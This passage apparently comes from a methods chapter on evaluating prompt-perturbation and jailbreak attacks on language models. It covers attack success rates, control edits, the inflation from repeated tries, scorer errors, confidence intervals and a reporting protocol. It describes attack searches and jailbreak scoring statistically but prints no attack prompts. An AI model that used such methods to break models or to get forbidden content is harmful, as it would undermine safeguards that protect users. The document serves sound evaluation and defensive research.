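Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, compared reruns with harmless rewordings, such as labels around the request. They used 150 tasks in which a model has to call a software function correctly. Over ten reruns at temperature zero, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the tasks ever changed verdict. The paper reports that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning, but this seems to compare unlike quantities. The figure for reruns is the spread of a score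 averaged over 150 tasks, whereas the figure for rewordings is the spread of differences on single tasks, which is naturally much larger. Their published figures imply roughly these shares of verdicts that differ:

| Model | Between two runs of one prompt | Between two harmless wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

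On this basis, rewording changed many more verdicts than rerunning for the smallest model but no more for Llama 3.3 70B. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) found a similar pattern in the meaning of answers to questions about bird flu. For Gemini 3 Flash, rewording the prompt had no detectable effect beyond that of rerunning it. GPT-5's answers varied slightly more between reruns than between rewordings on 13 of 15 questions. Evaluators therefore need to measure run-to-run variation on the model and task they are studying.

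### Control edits

To find out how much of a measured ASR the attack's edit is responsible for, an evaluator can run the unedited prompt again and also try random edits of about the same size, applying the same success rule to everything. Results for 100 eligible inputs might look like this:

| Prompt | Outputs scored as wrong |
|---|---|
| Original, run again | 4 |
| Random harmless edit | 11 |
| Attack's edit | 25 |

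The attack's edit broke 14 more inputs than a random edit did, which is the evidence that the attack chooses its edits well. The 11 inputs that the random edit broke still matter for measuring how the model copes with typos, although about 4 of them would probably have failed with no edit at all.

Making a harmless edit to the prompt can show whether the scorer tends to flag unfamiliar wording, because the edit changes the wording of the model's output. Rerunning the original prompt is not enough to reveal this tendency, since the score stays the same if the model returns the same text.

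Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* that a control can change a conclusion. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased one sentence. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender.

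Their main control is a paraphrase that changes nearly the same share of tokens as the edit under test, because larger edits tend to change more answers. They also tried adding a fixed, irrelevant sentence before the prompt and sampling the unchanged prompt repeatedly. With these controls, most of the effects reported in an earlier medical study disappeared, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The method does not remove every effect, since it still detected gender bias when models guessed occupations from biographies.

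The choice of eligible inputs also affects the controls, because questions that the model gets right only half the time can become eligible by luck. Requiring five right answers in five clean runs would admit only about 3% of them. The ASR would then describe inputs that the model handles reliably, which are usually the ones an attack is meant to break.

### What a search adds

Most attacks try many edits on each input and report the best one. If an ineffective edit is scored as a success 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent tries is

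$$1 - (1-0.05)^k$$

which is 23% for 5 tries, 64% for 20 and 99% for 100. An attack that did nothing could therefore report an ASR of 64% by trying 20 edits per input.

The tries are rarely independent. If the scorer's mistakes all fall on the same 5% of inputs, perhaps because their references are wrong, then the false success rate after 20 tries is still 5%. Real cases probably fall between this and full independence, and giving the control the same 20 tries as the attack would show where.

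An attack that uses the scorer during its search is especially likely to end on one of the scorer's mistakes. Suppose each edit has a 2% chance of really breaking the output, and the scorer has the error rates used earlier. The scorer then flags 1.9% of all tries correctly and 7.8% wrongly. If the attack stops at the first flagged output, four out of five of the edits it returns are false successes. With up to 20 tries, it would report success on 87% of inputs but have found a working edit for only 17%. TransFool stops once BLEU has fallen far enough, so it may count a good paraphrase as a broken translation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which studied attempts to obtain forbidden content, found that an attack relying on many samples had the highest reported success rate in one comparison but the lowest after correction for the judge's false positives.

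The evaluator should therefore run the final edit again and have a second scorer judge the new output. The rerun removes failures that happened once by chance. The second scorer removes many of the first one's mistakes if it doesn't make the same ones. In the example, a second scorer with the same error rates but independent mistakes would confirm 16 of the 17 working edits and about 6 of the 70 false ones, so roughly three-quarters of the confirmed successes would be real. Two model graders that can both be misled by comments in code would work less well than a grader and a set of tests.

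When the attack edits an instruction shared by many samples, the evaluator can also search for the edit on half of the samples and measure the ASR on the other half. An edit that suited the first half only by chance will then have no advantage on the second.

### One try, any of several, or most repeats

Success on one try and success on the best of several are different quantities, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A third option is to run one fixed edit several times and count a success only if most of the outputs are wrong. The table compares the three rates for two hypothetical models, using one fixed edit per input. The first model has a 20% chance of failing on each try, whatever the input. The second fails every time on 20% of the inputs and never on the rest.

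| Success means | Every input fails 20% of the time | A fifth of inputs always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on one try | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong on at least one of 10 tries | 89% | 20% |
| Wrong on more than half of 10 tries | 0.6% | 20% |

The success rate on a single try describes what happens to a user who makes a typo and reads one answer. The rate at which at least one of $k$ tries succeeds applies to an attacker who can keep trying and recognise a success. That rate means little unless the study gives $k$ and says whether the tries are different edits or repeats of the same edit. To show that a particular edit reliably breaks a particular input, a study needs to repeat the edit and count a success only when most of the repeats succeed.

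To judge a fixed edit fairly, an evaluator has to run the original prompt repeatedly too. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) generates ten programs from each original prompt and ten from each edited one, at a temperature of 0.8. Ten programs per prompt are enough to detect only large effects. If 9 of 10 programs pass before the edit and 4 of 10 pass after it, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for such counts, gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. Testing hundreds of edits this way would produce some significant results by chance, so the study adjusts its p-values for the number of tests.

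### Confidence intervals and paired tests

If an attack succeeds on 12 of 50 inputs, the measured ASR is 24%, but another 50 inputs could easily have given a different figure. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. With $\hat p$ the measured rate, $n$ the number of inputs and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

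The 95% Wilson interval for 12 successes in 50 attempts runs from 14% to 37%. It also works when an attack never succeeds. For 0 in 50, its upper limit is 7%, whereas the simpler textbook formula gives an interval of zero width.

This interval accounts for the choice of inputs but not for scoring errors. If the scorer has the error rates used earlier, correcting both ends gives 7% to 34%, which still ignores uncertainty in those rates. The interval also assumes that the inputs are independent. If all 50 share one edited instruction, the interval applies to that instruction and gives little information about how other edits of the same kind would perform.

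To compare two attacks, it is best to run both on the same inputs and look at the inputs where they differ. Suppose attack A breaks 20 of 100 inputs and attack B breaks 30:

| | B breaks it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A breaks it | 15 | 5 |
| A fails | 15 | 65 |

The 80 inputs on which the attacks agree don't help to separate them. On the other 20, B alone succeeds on 15 and A alone on 5. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time, the same as getting at least 15 heads or at least 15 tails in 20 coin tosses. This calculation is the sign test, also known as the exact form of McNemar's test. Treating the results as if they came from separate sets of inputs gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the evaluator would miss the difference. The same test can compare an attack with its control.

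Running each prompt several times and averaging the results also helps. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates the variation between runs from the variation due to the choice of questions, and averaging can reduce only the first. On HumanEval's 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of single runs can detect a difference between two typical models only if it is at least 11 points. Pairing the results by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

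### Ordinary prompt sensitivity in Brittlebench

Brittlebench gives an idea of how much harmless edits matter for fairly recent models. Romanou and colleagues checked 2,400 edited questions with GPT-5 as a judge, and it found only five in which the edit had removed or altered something needed for the answer. The table gives the loss of accuracy in points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, for the most damaging edit of each kind, with 95% intervals in brackets:

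| Kind of edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to words | 6.5 (4.2 to 10.1) | 9.3 (4.1 to 17.2) | 9.4 (5.0 to 17.2) |
| Padding | 1.9 (0.2 to 4.8) | 0.8 (0.0 to 10.9) | 21.6 (15.1 to 28.5) |
| Added context | 1.6 (0.3 to 4.5) | 4.8 (0.6 to 11.6) | 14.8 (9.1 to 20.3) |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 (0.0 to 1.5) | 5.7 (0.7 to 12.4) | 0.0 (0.0 to 1.1) |

To calculate the intervals, a program drew six benchmarks at random from the original six, allowing repeats, and recalculated the loss. It did this 10,000 times and kept the middle 95% of the results. The intervals therefore show how much the loss depends on which benchmarks the study used. They don't include uncertainty from the questions within each benchmark or from rerunning the model, because every prompt ran only once.

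Almost none of the lower limits falls below zero, even where an edit sometimes helped, which suggests that the program picked the most damaging edit anew in each round. The worst of several edits will usually show some loss by chance, so a lower limit just above zero is weak evidence of real harm.

Romanou and colleagues also calculated what share of the variation in right and wrong answers came from changes of wording. If a model answers a fraction $p$ of a question's versions correctly, that question contributes $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the verdict never changes and largest when half the versions fail. The average contribution divided by the total variance gives a brittleness score, which was about one half for most of the open models and above one quarter for the commercial ones. They describe the score as an upper limit because single runs mix the effect of wording with run-to-run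 variation.

Picking the worst edit raises the measured loss here, just as it does in a search. The 6.5-point loss for Claude Opus 4.5 came from inserting runs of extra spaces. The average loss over all six word-level edits was 3.2 points, and for GPT-5 the average was 5.5 points, compared with 9.3 for the worst edit. Some of these edits also change more of the text than a user's mistakes would, since the typo edit gives each word a 50% chance of being altered. Even so, an attack that searched for the most harmful wording and lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score on these benchmarks by three points would have done no better than an average word-level edit chosen without any search.

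## Comparing and combining success rates across tasks

Suppose that studies of sentiment classification, translation and code generation each report an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%. This means that after the edit, 40 of every 100 eligible reviews got a wrong label, 40 of every 100 translations scored below a BLEU threshold, and 40 of every 100 generated programs failed at least one test. The matching percentages are weak evidence that the three tasks are equally fragile.

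One reason is that the scorers make different mistakes. The table applies the correction for scoring errors to three scorers with invented error rates. These rates reflect known weaknesses: BLEU penalizes good paraphrases, and short test suites miss faults.

| Task and scorer | Wrong outputs caught | Acceptable outputs flagged | Measured ASR | Corrected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, label match | 98% | 1% | 40% | 40% |
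| Translation, BLEU threshold | 70% | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| Code, a few tests per problem | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The tasks also differ in how often a model can be right by luck. If an edit reduces a model to guessing between two equally common labels, the model will still be right half the time, so the ASR will be only 50% even though the edit has completely destroyed the model's ability to do the task. With four equally common labels the ASR would be 75%, and in translation or programming, where guessing almost never works, it would be close to 100%. An ASR of 40% on a two-label task could therefore mean that the model was guessing on 80% of the inputs.

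The same metric name can refer to different success rules in different tasks. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports "post-attack accuracy" for two tasks. In one it is the share of inputs that keep their correct label, and in the other it is the share of responses that a safety model judges safe. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) describes the evaluation of robustness as fragmented, with no unified metrics or benchmarks.

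### One attack, two success rules

Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, used two success rules for a single attack. The attack edits a piece of code by adding lines that do nothing, restructuring loops and conditions, reordering statements and renaming variables. The targets were three small models, which had to say whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), say whether a function has a security flaw, or describe a function in a sentence. Only eligible inputs counted. The averages over the three models were:

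| Task | What counts as success | Clean score | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | The label becomes wrong | 96–97% accuracy | 35.5% |
| Vulnerability detection | The label becomes wrong | 64–65% accuracy | 98.5% |
| Code summarization | BLEU-4 falls to 0 | BLEU-4 of 19–20 | 73.5% |

BLEU-4 is the usual BLEU. Summarization looks twice as fragile as clone detection, but a BLEU of zero is poor evidence that a summary is wrong. Suppose the reference is "returns the largest value in the list":

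| Summary | Correct? | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| "gets the maximum element of a list" | Yes | 0 |
| "returns the smallest value in the list" | No | 48.9 |

The correct summary shares only the words "the" and "list" with the reference, and no two consecutive words, so its unsmoothed BLEU score is zero and the attack counts as a success. With sacreBLEU's default smoothing, the summary would score 7.8 and the attack would count as a failure. The wrong summary keeps most of the reference's wording, so the attack counts as a failure with or without smoothing.

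Duan and colleagues kept the zero rule to compare their results with earlier attacks, and acknowledge that it may not fully capture changes in meaning. The low clean scores probably make this problem worse, because a clean summary is eligible if its score is above zero, which requires only one four-word run shared with the reference. "Returns the maximum value in the list" qualifies because of "value in the list". If the model then describes the edited code as "gets the maximum element of a list", the evaluator records a success although both summaries are right. Since the rule also misses errors like "smallest", the true rate could be above or below 73.5%.

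The two classification tasks share a success rule, but their success rates differ by 63 percentage points, probably because the vulnerability detectors were not much better than chance before the attack. If a model reliably classified 28% of inputs and picked at random between two equally common labels for the rest, it would score 64%, and more than half of its correct answers would be due to chance. Restricting the count to eligible inputs still includes those chance answers, which a small edit can easily change.

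The evidence that the edits were valid also differs by task. For vulnerability detection, the team could run about 88% of the eligible programs before and after the edit. When they counted only edits that left the program's behaviour unchanged, the ASR for one model, CodeBERT, fell from 98.8% to 97.6%. The code for the other two tasks came in fragments they could not run, so they relied on static checks, similarity scores and human ratings.

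### The performance drop rate

Zhu and colleagues faced the same problem in PromptRobust, which scores some tasks by accuracy and others by F1 or BLEU. Their solution was the performance drop rate (PDR), which divides each score by its own clean value. If $M$ is the score of one output, then

$$\text{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in D} M\big(f([P+\delta, x]),\, y\big)}{\sum_{(x,y)\in D} M\big(f([P, x]),\, y\big)}$$

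Equal PDRs on different tasks don't necessarily mean equally bad losses. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the PDR is $1 - 60/90$, or 33%. If BLEU falls from 30 to 20, it is $1 - 20/30$, also 33%. The fall in accuracy means that the edit broke at least a third of the right answers. The fall in BLEU could mean that a third of the translations became useless, that all of them moved somewhat further from the reference's wording, or that the model began adding an introductory sentence.

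Unlike the ASR, the PDR also subtracts repairs from breakages. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, show how much this can hide. They added an unsupported health claim to each prompt, with a note that it was unsupported. Two of their models changed their answers about equally often:

| Model | Answers that changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | PDR | Possible ASR |
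|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | about 19.5% | 60% | 54% | 10% | 10% to 21% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | about 19.5% | 66% | 58% | 12% | 12% to 21% |

The last column is derived from the others. Qwen's accuracy fell by 6 points, so at least 6 of every 100 answers must have changed from right to wrong. Nearly 13 could have done so if almost 7 others changed from wrong to right. Zhao and Yang conclude that GPT-4.1 Nano changed more right answers to wrong ones, while Qwen more often swapped one wrong label for another. That may be so, but the figures are also consistent with Qwen having made more changes than GPT-4.1 Nano both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Qwen certainly corrected some wrong answers, because its accuracy rose by 2 points on one of the three datasets.

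A low clean score makes the PDR unstable. The PDR cannot exceed 100%, but it has no lower limit. Zhu and colleagues tested the chat model Vicuna on instructions that BertAttack had edited to fool a different model, T5. The average PDR was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67, which taken literally means that the edits improved Vicuna's scores by an average of 139%. Vicuna's average clean scores on the classification sets were only 13% to 50% and varied widely between instructions, so some clean scores were probably close to zero.

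A single such case can dominate the average. Suppose nine instructions each fall from 40% to 20%, a PDR of 0.5, while a tenth rises from 2% to 30%, a PDR of −14. The average PDR is −0.95, which looks like a large improvement, although nine of the ten instructions lost half their score. Adding up the scores before dividing gives a PDR of $1 - 210/362$, or 0.42, which is a much better summary.

Small test sets cause a milder version of this problem. *AgentPerturb* (2026) uses the same relative measure to compare ten frontier models working as agents, with 25 tasks from each benchmark. If a model passed 15 of 25 clean tasks and 45% of the perturbed runs, its PDR would be 25%. If it had passed one fewer clean task by chance, the PDR would be 20%.

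Trying more edits of each prompt increases the measured damage, just as it increases the ASR. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures the robustness of code generation by the worst result over several edited versions of each prompt. The relative drop in performance for the code model CodeGen grew as the number of versions rose from one to ten. The paper recommends five versions as a compromise between coverage and computation.

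### Why translation looked more robust than classification

PromptRobust was one of the first papers to compare prompt edits across many tasks, and researchers still cite its figures. It covers 13 datasets and 4,788 edited instructions. Some instructions describe the task and others give the model a role, each with and without three worked examples. Word-level edits did the most damage, with an average effect of 39% according to the paper's summary, but no attack averages more than 33% in its results table.

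Averaging over every model tested on a task gives a PDR of 27% for the nine classification datasets (including one of multiple-choice questions) and 10% for the two translation datasets. The averages for each model suggest a simple reason:

| Model | Classification | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 69% | not tested |
| Llama 2 | 51% | not tested |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 15% |
| T5-large | 13% | 14% |
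| GPT-4 | 8% | 3% |
| UL2 | 5% | 10% |

The two least robust models have no translation scores. For the other four, the average is 11% for classification and 10% for translation. The test was also easier for GPT-4, because Zhu and colleagues could not afford to attack it directly and reused the edits they had made for ChatGPT. Without GPT-4, the averages are 12% and 13%. Nearly all of translation's apparent advantage therefore comes from the choice of models.

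The metric may still have affected the result. A label in the wrong form scores zero, but a translation with an extra sentence in front of it keeps part of its BLEU score. This would make translation look more robust than it is for users who need output in an exact format. BLEU can also fall when the translation is as good as before, which would make translation look less robust than it is. Measuring the metric's influence would require rescoring the same outputs with a different metric or asking people to read them.

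Clean scores also complicate comparisons between other tasks, because PDR measures the drop relative to the clean score. The edits lowered ChatGPT's score by roughly 4 points on mathematics and 16 on film-review sentiment, but its PDR was 33% on mathematics and 17% on sentiment. Its average clean score was 13% on mathematics and 93% on sentiment. The point drops are estimates, since the clean averages cover more instructions than the team attacked.

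### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a measured success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the definition of success, the inputs and the number of tries. They write about attempts to obtain forbidden content, but the argument applies to any attack. A comparison requires *conceptual coherence*, meaning that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and *measurement validity*, meaning that each measured rate is a sound estimate of its underlying probability.

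They illustrate incoherence with a medical example: comparing three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one would make no sense, however many patients took part. They found the same mistake in a published comparison of two attacks with success rates of 89% and 31%. For the higher rate, a request counted as a success if the best of 392 responses succeeded, while the lower rate was based on a single response per request.

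Measurement validity can fail even if the judge is equally accurate for both systems being compared. In another of their examples, the true success rate is 50% against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The 46% results if the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, and the 60% results if those figures are 90% and 30%.

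Success rates for translation and code generation usually aren't directly comparable. The comparison becomes more meaningful if the evaluator first defines failure in a way that fits every task, such as "a competent user would reject this output". Label matching, translation metrics and code tests then all estimate how often that failure occurs. Human raters can apply the definition to a sample of outputs from each task, and the evaluator can use their verdicts to correct each rate. Raters may still set a higher standard for programs than for translations, but they can discuss and report the standard they used.

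Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the scorer alone can matter. The study concerns attempts to obtain forbidden content, and it applied three scoring procedures to the same 150 cases (50 requests to each of three models):

| Scorer | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the response contains no listed refusal phrase | 144 of 150 | 96.0% |
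| Trained classifier | 94 of 150 | 62.7% |
| Model grader following written criteria | 4 of 150 | 2.7% |

The attack ranked first of eight by the phrase check and the classifier, but last by the model grader. The team read the 50 final responses from one model and found that 31 only restated the request. Such a response contains no refusal phrase, so the phrase check counts it as a success even though it doesn't answer the request. Checks for ordinary tasks can go wrong in the same way if they test for only one sign of failure and count every other output as acceptable.

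The disagreement did not always go in the same direction. For another attack, the classifier found no successes in 150 cases and the model grader found 56. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the individual responses, so we can't tell from the study which scorer was most accurate. The procedures also chose among multiple responses in different ways, so the gap between 96.0% and 2.7% reflects differences in how they selected responses as well as how they judged them.

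They also changed the number and arrangement of tries for two attacks on one model, and the attack that had led by 32 points then trailed by 50. In a separate control, they sent each unedited request 100 times. The measured success rate was 100% with the phrase check and 50% with the model grader, even though there was no attack.

### One pooled number

A single figure for all three tasks helps a company choose one model to classify, translate and write code, and it fits in a summary too short for a table. Averaging over tasks also reduces the noise from small test sets. A robustness figure can add information that a clean score lacks. In *AgentPerturb*, models with identical clean scores could lose very different amounts under perturbation, and Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of edit changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases.

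Some of that reordering may come from scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared model rankings across different prompt wordings. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.30 when string rules scored the answers and 0.92 when a model grader did. One model's accuracy varied by 65 points across prompts under the string rules and by 17 points under the grader. The paper also found that well-designed string rules gave results about as stable as the grader's. A pooled ranking built on poor string matching could therefore favor models whose answers are easiest to parse.

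The main objection to pooling is that arbitrary choices can decide the result. Suppose two models have these success rates, where a lower rate is better:

| | Classification | Translation | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 50% | 20% | 26.7% |
| Model B | 25% | 20% | 30% | 25.0% |

Model B looks slightly more robust. If the evaluator lowers the BLEU threshold and both translation rates halve, the averages become 18.3% for A and 21.7% for B, and A looks more robust, although neither model has changed. Model A is more robust on classification and code with either threshold.

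Weighted formulas can behave even more strangely. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) combines three measures of change into one risk score:

$$0.8\,(1 - \text{SB}) + 0.1\,|\text{PDR}| + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{ed}}$$

SB is the BERTScore similarity between the clean and perturbed outputs. The PDR comes from ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an output shares with the reference. $\Delta_{\text{ed}}$ is the share of words that changed between the two outputs. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the PDR, an edit that improves the ROUGE-L score by 20% adds as much risk as one that lowers it by 20%. Losing a third of the ROUGE-L score adds 0.033 to the risk score, less than the 0.06 added by rewording 60% of a correct answer. The risk score may be useful for measuring how much outputs change, but it reflects poorly how often they become wrong.

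Differences in task difficulty also complicate an average across tasks. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that models were least robust on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and most robust on IMDB film reviews, in line with how well they did on each. Adding harder tasks to a benchmark will therefore tend to make every model look more fragile.

An average success rate across tasks is reasonable for ranking models if every model faces the same inputs, edits, scorers and number of tries, and if the ranking holds under moderate changes to the thresholds and weights. The rates for each task should appear beside the average. The average shouldn't be described as the share of attacks that succeed, because it mixes different definitions of success.

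### What to report

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what a study measures, making sure that the quantities are comparable, checking that the test inputs suit the definition, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack. For prompt edits, this leads to the following protocol:

1. Define failure in words before choosing a scorer, and use the same definition for every task.
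2. Give the number of eligible inputs and the test that made them eligible.
3. Describe the edit filter and say how rejected edits enter the count.
4. Name the scorer and its version, including the smoothing method for BLEU, the test suite for code and the full prompt for a model grader.
5. Fix the threshold before seeing the attack's results.
6. State how many edits the attack tried per input and how many times it ran each one.
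7. Report a control that had the same number of tries.
8. Have people label a sample of perturbed outputs, and report how many wrong outputs the scorer caught and how many acceptable ones it flagged.
9. Count the failures by type, and publish the individual outputs if possible.

The report should include the grader's prompt because rewording it can change the verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini as graders, giving each two prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The response that the grader usually preferred was the same under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions for GPT-4o-mini and 7 of 10 for GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but *JudgeSense* (2026) also argues that evaluators need to measure a grader's sensitivity to its prompt, not assume it is small.

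The table shows a completed report for an invented study of typos, in which failure means that a competent user would reject the output:

| | Sentiment classification | Translation | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible inputs | 440 of 500, right label | 240 of 300, no serious error found | 150 of 200, all tests passed |
| Edit filter | Two readers agree that the task is unchanged; rejected edits count as failed attacks | Same | Same |
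| Scorer and version | Label after an answer marker, script 1.2 | Model grader, dated version, prompt 4 | Test suite 2.0, about 700 tests per problem |
| Threshold | Wrong label or no usable label | Any serious change of meaning, wrong language or wrong task | At least one failed test |
| Tries | 5 edits per input; only a fresh run of the chosen edit counts | Same | Same |
| Successful attacks | 88 | 60 | 45 |
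| ASR (95% interval) | 20% (17–24%) | 25% (20–31%) | 30% (23–38%) |
| Control: random typos, same tries | 7% | 10% | 12% |
| Scorer validation: wrong outputs caught, acceptable outputs flagged | 99%, 1% | 80%, 10% | 95%, 2% |
| ASR corrected for scoring errors | 19% | 21% | 30% |
| Failures by type | 60 wrong labels, 22 unusable answers, 6 refusals | 42 changes of meaning, 9 wrong tasks, 6 wrong languages, 3 refusals | 27 wrong results, 12 crashes or timeouts, 6 replies without code |

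The control rate for random typos is higher in translation than in classification, but scoring errors could account for all of translation's 10%, because the grader flags 10% of acceptable outputs. Correcting for scoring errors leaves a control rate of about 6% for classification. The same correction shrinks the gap between the two attack rates from 5 points to 2, which is too small to show that translation is more fragile.
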